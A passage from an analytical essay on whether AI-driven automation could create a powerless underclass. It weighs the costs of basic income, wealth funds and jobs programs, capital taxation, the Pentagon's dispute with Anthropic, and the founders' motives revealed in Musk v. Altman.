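Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needed human labor. They think real power can come from "being necessary for production or in being sufficient for destruction", and that destructive power may be widely shared even when productive power is not. AI might enable many more people to do enormous harm, for instance by engineering a virus. Threatening to release one unless paid $100,000 a year would be a crime, but Trammell and Patel regard its illegality as a political fact that people could change. They hope for a system in which ordinary people have enough power to demand a say in lawmaking but too little to devastate the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people now maintain by going to the gym.

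Oman's rulers did share money because they feared a rebellion, but threats of violence have serious problems as a foundation for democracy. A strike becomes more powerful as more people join, which gives majorities an advantage, but a virus is equally dangerous however many people its owner speaks for. Workers can also end a strike after a day, while a virus can't be recalled once someone releases it. A government facing such threats would have a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and probably broad support for doing so. Von Knebel raises a similar problem with cheap autonomous drones. They might give citizens a way to resist a government, but only if they spread so widely that dangerous people had them too.

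Peaceful disruption has a better record than violence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About half of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns attracted many more participants, which made it easier to halt the economy and to persuade soldiers and officials to change sides. Full automation would undermine both of these sources of pressure.

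People might still be able to obstruct AI infrastructure. Data centers and power lines are large and cannot move, and companies often need local government permits to build them. Opponents who blocked enough sites could win concessions while the AI economy was still growing. That leverage would shrink once companies had built most of what they needed, or could build in places where nobody lived.

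### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Rulers and the owners of AI, discussed so far mostly as one elite, came into conflict in 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work.

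Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtained vital AI technology during a conflict. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

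The ruling may not be the last word. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. That record suggests it will probably agree to a rehearing, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

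The case is good evidence that owning a leading AI model does not yet put a company beyond the government's reach. It supports Borretti's view that shareholders depend on the state, and Krier's view that ownership does not determine who has power. However, the government stopped buying from Anthropic and restricted its own contractors, but could have taken much stronger action, such as taking over the company or its models. It could also turn to other AI suppliers, so the dispute is a weak test of what would happen if the state depended on a single company.

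For people without economic value, it matters more whether citizens can control the government than whether the government can control AI companies. The evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic could sue, and one court ruled in its favor, so the law still limited the executive to some extent. But the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, could make a government less dependent on its citizens' cooperation. The Pentagon said it wanted only lawful uses, but that protects citizens only as long as they can influence what the law allows.

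## Whether redistribution could prevent an underclass

If people without wages keep enough political power to make governments act, governments could pay them an income, give them property that earns one, or arrange for them to keep working. Each measure would prevent a different part of what people mean by an underclass.

Income from the government would prevent poverty but leave people dependent on the state. Owning shares would make them less dependent, because a government that wanted to stop their dividends would have to confiscate the shares, which is usually harder than cutting a budget. A job would help most with status, since people tend to respect those who seem to contribute. It would also give workers economic leverage, but only if someone needed the work enough for a strike to matter.

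### What $1,000 a month would cost

Basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions attached. Giving each of 340 million Americans $1,000 a month would cost

340 million × $12,000 ≈ $4.1 trillion a year.

The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so the payments would take about 13 percent of output. The federal government collected a little over $5 trillion in revenue in 2025, and most of that already pays for something else.

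A public wealth fund, a state-managed fund that owns assets for all citizens, could pay the same amount without a yearly tax. At a 4 percent yield, it would need about $100 trillion, more than half of American households' net worth of roughly $180 trillion. The fund would be nearly seven times as large as the world's 100 major sovereign wealth funds combined, which hold $15 trillion according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. It would hold $300,000 per person, about what Norway's fund holds for each Norwegian. But Norway spent three decades investing oil revenue in foreign companies, and the United States has no comparable windfall yet.

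The $4.1 trillion overstates the burden while most people still work, because workers would pay some of it back in tax. A couple who receive $24,000 and pay $20,000 more in tax are only $4,000 better off. Under full automation, far fewer people would have earnings to tax, so owners would have to pay nearly all of the $4.1 trillion.

The payment is also modest. Someone living alone on $12,000 a year would be below the official poverty line of about $16,000. A family of four would get $48,000, which is well above its poverty line but far below the current median household income.

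Growth would reduce the share of output needed for the payment. If output tripled, $1,000 a month would take about 4 percent of it. The table uses three long-run forecasts from the survey by Karger and colleagues, plus one much faster rate for illustration.

| Yearly growth | Source of the figure | Years until output triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Economists, overall | 44 |
| 3.5% | Economists, rapid AI progress | 32 |
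| 5.3% | AI experts, rapid AI progress | 21 |
| 20% | Illustration | 6 |

Unless growth is explosive, it will not make a basic income cheap in time to help anyone who loses a job in the next decade. A payment that stayed at $1,000 while output tripled would fall further behind other incomes. If land prices rose with output, it would buy a third as much land. A payment that kept up with the economy would always cost about 13 percent of output.

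Faster growth would probably raise a fund's returns too. At a 20 percent return, a $20 trillion fund would earn enough to pay everyone. But if it paid out all its earnings, it would stay the same size while private fortunes grew. If those fortunes grew by 15 percent a year, the fund could pay out only 5 percent of its value each year without losing its share of the country's wealth, and it would have to start with about $80 trillion to make the same payments.

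### Giving everyone shares

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed an "American Equity Fund" that would distribute company shares and dollars equally among all adults. Each year, large companies, including those outside AI, would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of their land's value in dollars.

Altman put the value of American companies at $50 trillion and of private land at $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years but lose 15 percent because of the tax. The yearly revenue would then be

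($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 2.5% = $3.4 trillion,

or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. (Altman gives $13,500.) This assumes that the tax reaches nearly all companies, although Altman would exempt those below some unspecified size.

Companies would pay by issuing new shares, which dilutes existing ones. An investor who bought no more shares would have her percentage of a company halved in about 28 years. Altman prefers this to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them offshore. He admits that his plan would tempt companies to pay money to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, since a smaller company would owe fewer shares. The full rates would apply only after the economy had grown by 50 percent.

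Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to set a permitted range for the tax, so that voters could not keep raising the payments they received. If the range included a minimum, it would also protect recipients from a government that wanted to pay them less.

People could not sell or borrow against their future payments, but the plan does not stop them from selling shares they have already received. Someone with rent to pay and no wages might well sell, and the buyers would be people who could afford to save. Ownership could become concentrated again within a generation. Trammell and Patel consider an unusual remedy, a legal limit on how fast poorer people may spend the assets that they and their heirs will live on. They also suggest a minimum rate of spending for the rich, to keep large fortunes from outgrowing everyone else's.

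OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a 13-page policy paper. The company calls for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", in a passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would buy shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves open where the fund's money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

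A possible source of money emerged in the summer, when OpenAI was reported to have offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares to the government (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put the company's value at $850 billion. Five percent of that is $42.5 billion, which at a 4 percent yield would pay each American $5 a year. The company would have to become 100 times as valuable for the payment to reach $500.

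Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would take a far larger stake: half the stock of the largest AI companies, through a one-time tax. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone just over $1,000.

| Plan | Yearly payment |
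|---|---|
| $1,000 a month | $12,000 per person |
| Altman's tax on companies and land | $13,500 per adult, after ten years |
| Sanders's fund, paying out 5 percent | About $1,000 per person |
| OpenAI's reported offer, at the full 5 percent stake and a 4 percent yield | About $5 per person |

At the leading AI companies' 2026 valuations, even a half stake in them would not pay anyone enough to live on. Sanders's office expects the payments to grow with the companies, and says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would own half of the companies, so its dividends would shrink if they lost value.

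Sanders's bill would redistribute control as well as money. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them.

Sanders's proposed tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, including new companies once they reach that size, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A founder with annual sales of $199 million would therefore lose half the company by selling a little more. Many founders would probably stop growing their companies, split them up or move them abroad, so the threshold seems badly designed even for people who support the tax's aim.

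Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it had not passed by December 2026. However, some Republicans support the idea of a public stake. President Trump has talked of "giving back something to the public", according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, though Stan found no legal mechanism for doing it. Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution", or spreading ownership in advance, to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

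The United States already has a small program of this kind. Under a 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The program gives nothing to today's workers. An account would hold about $3,400 when the child turned 18 if it earned 7 percent a year, or almost $27,000 if it earned 20 percent. Neither amount would support an adult for long.

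### Keeping people in work

Jack Clark's idea of using money from AI to employ more teachers and nurses would keep people in work. Clark told Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, that wage subsidies could raise pay in these jobs, and that people already want more humans doing them.

The number of people needing new work would be a difficulty. The economists in Karger's survey expected rapid AI progress to eliminate roughly 10 million jobs by 2050. The United States has about seven million schoolteachers and registered nurses, so those two occupations would have to more than double to absorb everyone. Home care, childcare and similar work could take many of the rest, though not everyone who lost a job would be good at it.

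Ten million public jobs at $60,000 each would cost $600 billion a year, about 2 percent of output and a small fraction of the cost of a basic income. Public employment is the cheaper policy as long as most people still have ordinary jobs, but if 100 million people needed public jobs, it would cost $6 trillion a year, more than paying everyone $1,000 a month.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a jobs program modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. In his op-ed *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) calls for funding it with a tax on tokens, the small units of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage, and on the computing power behind them. Large corporations would pay a higher rate than individuals. Officials would adjust the rate so that the program created jobs as fast as AI eliminated them.

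A fixed tax per token would not work for long, because AI gets cheaper quickly. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1, or 10 percent. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, the tokens cost 77 cents and the same $1 is a tax of 130 percent. Casar's adjustable rate could deal with this. Measuring computing power would help catch companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

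Casar also wants the tax to save existing jobs. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI, which in effect rewards them for automating, but this reward is small compared with the savings on wages. A company that replaces a $60,000 clerk with $5,000 of computing saves about $4,600 in payroll tax and $55,000 in salary after the cost of the computing. To keep the clerk competitive, the government would have to tax the computing at almost 1,200 percent. A moderate tax would save jobs only where AI was barely cheaper than a person, so its main use would be to raise money.

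Anthropic's proposals depend on how high unemployment rises. At around 5 percent, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends training grants, easier licensing rules, wider access to investment accounts, and wage insurance. Under wage insurance, a worker who lost a $60,000 job and took one at $40,000 might receive half the difference for a few years. At 10 percent, the paper prioritizes larger unemployment benefits. Anthropic considers basic income and public funds only for unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain of the right answers there. Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains, according to WBOC.

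This order makes sense because wage insurance and retraining only help workers who can move into another job. If a government kept relying on them as automation neared completion, it would be preparing people for jobs that machines were about to take.

A publicly funded job prevents an underclass only if people want the work done. If parents prefer human teachers, for example, a teacher paid from taxes has economic value in the ordinary sense, and a teachers' strike would still cause disruption. If officials invent tasks so that people can earn their checks, the job is in effect a welfare payment that requires attendance. Such a job might still be good for people who want structure and company, but their neighbors would probably recognize that the work wasn't needed.

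### What cash payments have done so far

The largest American trial of a guaranteed income came from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund. Starting in late 2020, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) reported that people with the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others. Their other income was about $1,500 a year lower, so most of the payment still added to their total income.

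In a companion paper, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Alexander Bartik and colleagues found that people who received payments for three years spent more and held more savings, but they also borrowed more, and their net worth hardly changed. A richer group might have saved more, but the result suggests that a government that wants people to own capital will have to give it to them directly.

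Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly every resident since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They found no fall in overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some residents worked less, while extra local spending created jobs for others.

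Both studies are good evidence that modest payments don't make people stop working, but weak evidence about an economy that doesn't need workers. Nearly everyone in the studies could still get a job, and the dividend supported local employment only because Alaskan shops and restaurants hire people. The OpenResearch money went to a few people in a large economy, so it could not push up rents as a national payment might. A three-year trial also can't show how people would live if they expected never to work.

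Residents can collectively own a public wealth fund and still depend on a yearly vote for their payments, as they do in Alaska. The state's fund holds more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident, but the dividend in 2025 was $1,000. Much of the money the state withdraws pays for government services instead. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, cut the dividend roughly in half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, because the legislature must approve the spending each year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. Individual accounts would give people a stronger claim to the money.

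### Whether taxing capital would hurt workers

Most of these plans would take money from the owners of capital. OpenAI's paper suggests higher taxes on corporate income, on capital gains at the top and perhaps on automated labor, as Fortune (2026) reported. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, would tax capital gains more and exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax, according to Fortune (2026). The exemption would help a nurse who earns less than that, but it would not help someone without earnings, who already owes no income tax.

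Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, a steeply progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They think such a tax would be easier to justify than high taxes are today, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters already regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They accept that the tax would slow growth by discouraging the saving that would drive it.

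Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying the tax as long as their labor still matters. Savers want a certain return for putting off their spending. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they fund fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more investment shrinks when machines become expensive. Trammell and Patel predict extreme inequality because machines could easily replace workers, but in Albrecht's view that same condition makes their remedy harmful.

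The earlier example with an elasticity of 2 makes it possible to test this. Machinery there loses 30 percent of its value a year, and investors stop adding machines when a dollar of it earns 33 cents. Now let the government take half of whatever is left after depreciation. A machine must then earn 36 cents, because 30 cents replace lost value, 3 go to the government and 3 to the saver. Investors stop sooner. Measured against an original output of 100, the long-run results are:

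| | No tax | Half of net returns taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, compared with the start | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Total wages | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 4.3 |

Wages fall by 5.1 and the tax raises 4.3. Workers would be worse off even if the government gave them every cent.

The answer changes if machinery loses only 10 percent of its value a year. Investors then need each dollar of machinery to earn 13 cents a year, and in this example it always earns at least 16, however much machinery exists. Suppose owners have accumulated 100 times the original capital. Workers earn 276, and owners have about 840 left after replacing worn-out machines. A 25 percent tax on that income would raise 210, enough to increase workers' incomes immediately by about three-quarters. The tax would increase the earnings investors need from 13 cents to 14, so they would keep building, but more slowly,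 and wages would also grow more slowly.

Albrecht is therefore right when returns have fallen to the minimum that savers accept, but Trammell and Patel have the better case if returns stay above it. Albrecht goes too far in applying the same objection to a world where capital grows forever, since that can only happen if capital earns more than savers require. A tax can take part of that surplus without stopping investment.

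Even the transitional case depends on savers being as sensitive to returns as Albrecht assumes. He calls this assumption a benchmark for the long run, not a fact about the world. Some billionaires would probably keep investing at lower returns because they could not spend the money.

Other taxes avoid part of the problem. Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances at especially high rates and adding to small ones. This should discourage saving less, because much of what people leave is money they had meant to spend themselves. They also discuss a flat consumption tax, paid back equally to everyone, which need not discourage saving at all in a fully automated economy. It would redistribute income but would not stop a few families from ending up with nearly all the capital.

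A land tax discourages nothing, because nobody can respond by making less land, but it can't raise more than the land earns. If natural resources received about 5 percent of American income, as they do worldwide, taxing all of it would raise around $1.5 trillion a year, or $380 a month per person. Taxing urban land would raise more. If Barnett is right that land will become the main bottleneck and pull wages down, land's share of income would rise, and a land tax could replace much of workers' lost wages.

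### Capital that moves abroad

Owners can also respond to a tax by investing elsewhere. They can usually let a factory wear out and build the next one in another country, rather than ship the old one abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all new money in the other country, that country will have twice as much capital after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, this takes less than a year.

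Full automation would also make it easier to move factories, because those that need no workers could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space. Low-tax countries would become harder to pressure. The United States forced Swiss banks to give up much of their secrecy after 2010 by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to them, and Switzerland's economy was too small for it to retaliate effectively. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

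For this reason Trammell and Patel want countries to tax capital together, though they are not optimistic. They hope AI could help by detecting cheating quickly and making threats of punishment believable. Albrecht points out that even a perfect agreement would only stop savers from moving their money, and they could still spend it instead of investing it.

A government can act alone by taxing companies according to where their customers are. Altman suggested such a test for his fund, based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if it kept selling to Americans. Anthropic has described a similar proposal by the tax expert David Gamage, which would also treat a multinational and all its subsidiaries as one company, so that it could not assign its profits to a tax haven. This kind of tax would be less effective under full automation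 if most people had little to spend and companies sold mainly to each other and to the rich, who can move.

Fear that wealthy people will leave already influences tax policy. In 2026 a Californian health workers' union collected enough signatures to put a 5 percent billionaire wealth tax on the November ballot, then offered to support a 2 percent tax if Governor Gavin Newsom backed it. Newsom still objected that a tax in a single state would drive entrepreneurs out, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*.

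### Countries without AI companies

Sanders's fund would pay Americans from its shares in AI companies that sell worldwide. If an American model replaces a call-center worker in Manila, the profit goes to the United States, and so would the dividend. The Philippine government could tax AI sales within its borders, but it has no leading AI company whose shares it could take.

Paying $1,000 a month to all 8.2 billion people would cost $98 trillion a year, about four-fifths of what the world now produces. Even $100 a month, which would transform life in the poorest countries, would cost almost $10 trillion. Rich countries give around $200 billion a year in aid, so they would have to give about 50 times as much to fund the smaller payment.

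Trammell and Patel expect redistribution between countries to become more valuable than it is today, because poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, but they call hoping for it "even more utopian". The political obstacle is that a displaced Filipino, unlike a displaced American, cannot vote for a larger share of American profits.

Cheaper goods and medical advice would still reach poor countries, and open-weight models would let local businesses use AI without paying an American developer. But people need some income to buy even cheap things. Policy work on the international side has barely begun. Anthropic's framework covers only the United States, though the company says the framework's principles should apply everywhere. One of the 14 projects that OpenAI agreed to fund in August 2026 includes a working group on international coordination. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for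 the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists $1 million in cash for all 14 projects, with results expected in 2027.

### Which measures voters prefer

Job loss is Americans' top worry about AI, according to polling described in the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. The institute, a policy group, favors expanding existing unemployment programs for everyone who loses a job, without requiring proof that AI was the cause. That seems wise, since even economists with payroll records for millions of workers struggle to tell which losses AI caused.

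Support for a basic income depends a good deal on what pollsters ask. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2020 about paying every adult $1,000 a month, 54 percent of Americans opposed it and 45 percent favored it. In 2017, Pew had asked people to imagine that robots and computers could do most human jobs. In that survey, 60 percent favored a guaranteed income that would cover basic needs, and 58 percent favored a national service program that would pay people for work even if machines could do it faster or more cheaply. The surveys also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that mass job loss would make payments more popular.

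The most popular measure in the 2017 survey, supported by about 85 percent of respondents, was to limit machines mainly to jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy for people. This would protect people's incomes, status and leverage without a new tax. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, it would eventually prevent almost all the output that could have paid for dividends.

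## Whether the concentration of power is deliberate

People can act deliberately without intending everything that follows from what they do. Suppose an insurance company replaces 100 clerks with software to cut its wage bill. One way to tell what the company intends is to ask what would make the plan fail. It would fail if the company had to rehire the clerks, but it would still succeed if all 100 found better jobs the next week. The company therefore intends to replace its clerks but does not intend to create an underclass, even if thousands of companies doing the same thing would create one.

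The same question can be asked about power. When a few people gain control of AI, there are four grades of intent they might have:

| Grade | What the people in charge want | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Power over others for its own sake | They give up money or other aims to keep control |
| Means | Power in order to do something else, such as get rich or keep AI safe | They seek control and tie it to another aim |
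| Accepted side effect | Something else, though they expect power to become concentrated | They predict the concentration and carry on |
| Result of competition | A different outcome, which none of them can bring about alone | They support rules that would bind their rivals too |

Suppose two AI companies can each develop AI slowly or quickly. If both go slowly, each gains 10. If only one hurries, it gains 15 and the other gets nothing. If both hurry, each gains 5. Each company gains more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up with 5 instead of 10. Neither can fix this alone, but both would benefit from a law that made everyone slow down. A company that opposes such a law therefore has a weaker claim that competition left it no choice, unless the law is badly designed or leaves out important rivals.

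Someone could also want control of AI without wanting an underclass. A founder might plan to run the world's most powerful AI company and share its profits generously. Other people would then be comfortable but dependent on the founder's goodwill.

### Critics who see a plan

Hightower (2026) makes the boldest accusation, that power is the goal, in the newspaper column *Big Tech Is Building a New Feudalism*. Hightower calls AI the key for Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and others to "impose a feudal, fascist, technocratic, rule over the rest of us". The column discusses data centers and the communities that object to them at length, but offers no evidence of what Musk or Bezos wants.

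Hart-Landsberg (2026) makes a more detailed case from the left in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*. It starts with a network of investors who met at the payments company PayPal, chiefly Peter Thiel, Musk and David Sacks. Thiel's investment fund owns stakes in Musk's SpaceX, xAI and Neuralink, and in the weapons maker Anduril. Sacks's fund has invested in SpaceX and xAI. According to Hart-Landsberg, Silicon Valley's billionaires have used their wealth and government allies to obtain corporate tax cuts, subsidies for chips and data centers, more fossil fuel production and an AI-driven military. Many also expect AI to bring limitless plenty and let people settle space, which Hart-Landsberg thinks gives them a reason to ignore present harm.

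Hart-Landsberg describes these men as "happy to destroy our lives in pursuit of mega-profits and a fantasy future". This charge differs from Hightower's. In this account, the billionaires' goals are profits and space travel, political power is a means to those goals, and the damage to workers is a side effect they accept.

Joel Kotkin makes the case from the right in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He thinks the heads of the largest technology companies have more power than any state except China, and compares them to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta. He says the company heads fear that a strong president could hamper their "drive for supreme power and ever more gargantuan profits". Part of his evidence is that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada. Such comparisons usually set a company's market value,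 which reflects all the future profits investors expect, against a country's output in a single year, so they greatly exaggerate the company's size.

Kotkin and Hart-Landsberg agree that technology billionaires are dangerous but disagree about almost everything else. Hart-Landsberg thinks President Trump largely shares the billionaires' agenda, while Kotkin thinks they have intimidated him. Hart-Landsberg links them to the right, but Kotkin replies that most of the industry still leans Democratic and that employees of leading AI companies have given Democrats almost ten times as much as Republicans this year. Employees' donations are weak evidence of what their bosses want, though Kotkin quotes a former business lobbyist who thinks the bosses go along with their staff out of fear.

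The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from defense work is hard to reconcile with either the view that AI companies are stronger than the state or the view that the companies and the government are all partners in one agenda. The government could not easily have shut out a company stronger than itself, and it would have had no reason to shut out a partner.

Other critics of the industry think AI can concentrate power without anyone planning it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame an economic system that rewards growth, speed and profit. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and make most people poorer, and says "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could corrode democracy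 without any "malign actors", by strengthening the existing tendency of capital to concentrate.

### What OpenAI's founders said in private

Executives' public statements reveal little about their motives, because they choose their words for an audience. Private messages are better evidence, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them public. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued, accusing co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission and enriching themselves. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, after a three-week trial in the spring of 2026, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. No court has therefore ruled on whether the accusations were true.

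OpenAI began as an attempt to stop someone else from controlling AI. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later, Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation and be used for "the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, he wrote, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) identifies the five as Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

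In the same email, Altman wrote that the laboratory should use AI for "individual empowerment" and that a future in which many people had it seemed safest. He apparently wanted AI to be widely available but wanted a few wealthy men to settle the hardest questions about it. Giving those men control was deliberate, though it was a means to an end.

By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers and therefore a company that could take investors' money. They then argued over who would control it. OpenAI (2024), which published many of the emails while Musk was suing it, says that he demanded a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. In one email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, which would leave him with about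 a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else on the board opposed him, "we should probably lose."

Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubted that this would happen. They told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", which they all feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create. Musk ended the negotiations within minutes.

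The remark about the title is the closest these messages come to evidence that someone wanted power for its own sake, but it was made about Musk by people who were negotiating against him. Musk's own statements present control as a means to other goals. His messages mostly concern keeping up with Google, and according to OpenAI he also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Brockman and Sutskever were also interested in money. In the same email, they admitted that they had not objected to Musk's terms earlier because they expected their shares to pay well within a few years. In his private notes from that month, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted the notes in the order that sent the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk's side quoted them out of context. Context could change what the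 notes imply about whether OpenAI deceived Musk, but it is unlikely to rule out money as a motive. Altman wrote in 2018 that he did not plan to take any shares because he was "not doing this for the money anyway". His colleagues had already asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his "political goals".

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, concluded from the trial that the founders' real motive was "power" rather than love of humanity (Axios, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026). The founders did fight over power, but mostly because each feared what someone else would do with it. They also seem to have assumed that a small group would be in charge, and they disagreed mainly about who would belong to it and whether one member could overrule the rest. The clearest exception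 to that assumption is a three-step plan by Brockman that ends with "Government project", followed by "when: ??".

*Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) finds that the price of computing clearly limited OpenAI's choices when it changed its structure, though how far profit drove the change is still disputed. In December 2018, Musk told OpenAI's other founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Only a few organizations can raise that much, so some concentration would have happened whatever the founders wanted.

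### Machines meant to do people's work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition shows that OpenAI set out to build machines able to do most paid work. It doesn't specify who should own the machines or what should happen to the people they outperform, though critics often cite it as an admission that the company aims to make workers worthless. The charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

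Developers' tests are more direct evidence of what they are building. Sun points out that developers increasingly test AI on real jobs. One test covers the work of investment bankers, consultants, corporate lawyers and doctors. OpenAI's test, GDPVal, covers 44 occupations, and the company's head of evaluations told her that its models now beat human professionals more than 80 percent of the time. Sun concludes that developers are "aiming directly at replacing human capabilities". That is true of the capabilities, but the tests don't show whether AI will replace the workers, because an AI that writes an excellent legal memo would score well whether a law firm used it to help its lawyers or to dismiss them.

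Mechanize clearly intends to replace workers, because its stated mission is full automation. But its founders expect most people to end up better off, so if they are wrong, they could cause an underclass without intending or expecting it.

### The profit cap

Until 2025, OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn at 100 times their initial investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The cap would have made little difference if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, but it would have sent far more money to the nonprofit if AI took over most of the economy.

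Suppose investors had put in $60 billion and OpenAI eventually paid out $50 trillion. With the cap, investors would have received at most $6 trillion and the nonprofit $44 trillion. After the change, the nonprofit owned roughly a quarter of the company, so it would receive about $13 trillion. That would still be an enormous charitable fortune, but private owners would receive about $37 trillion instead of $6 trillion.

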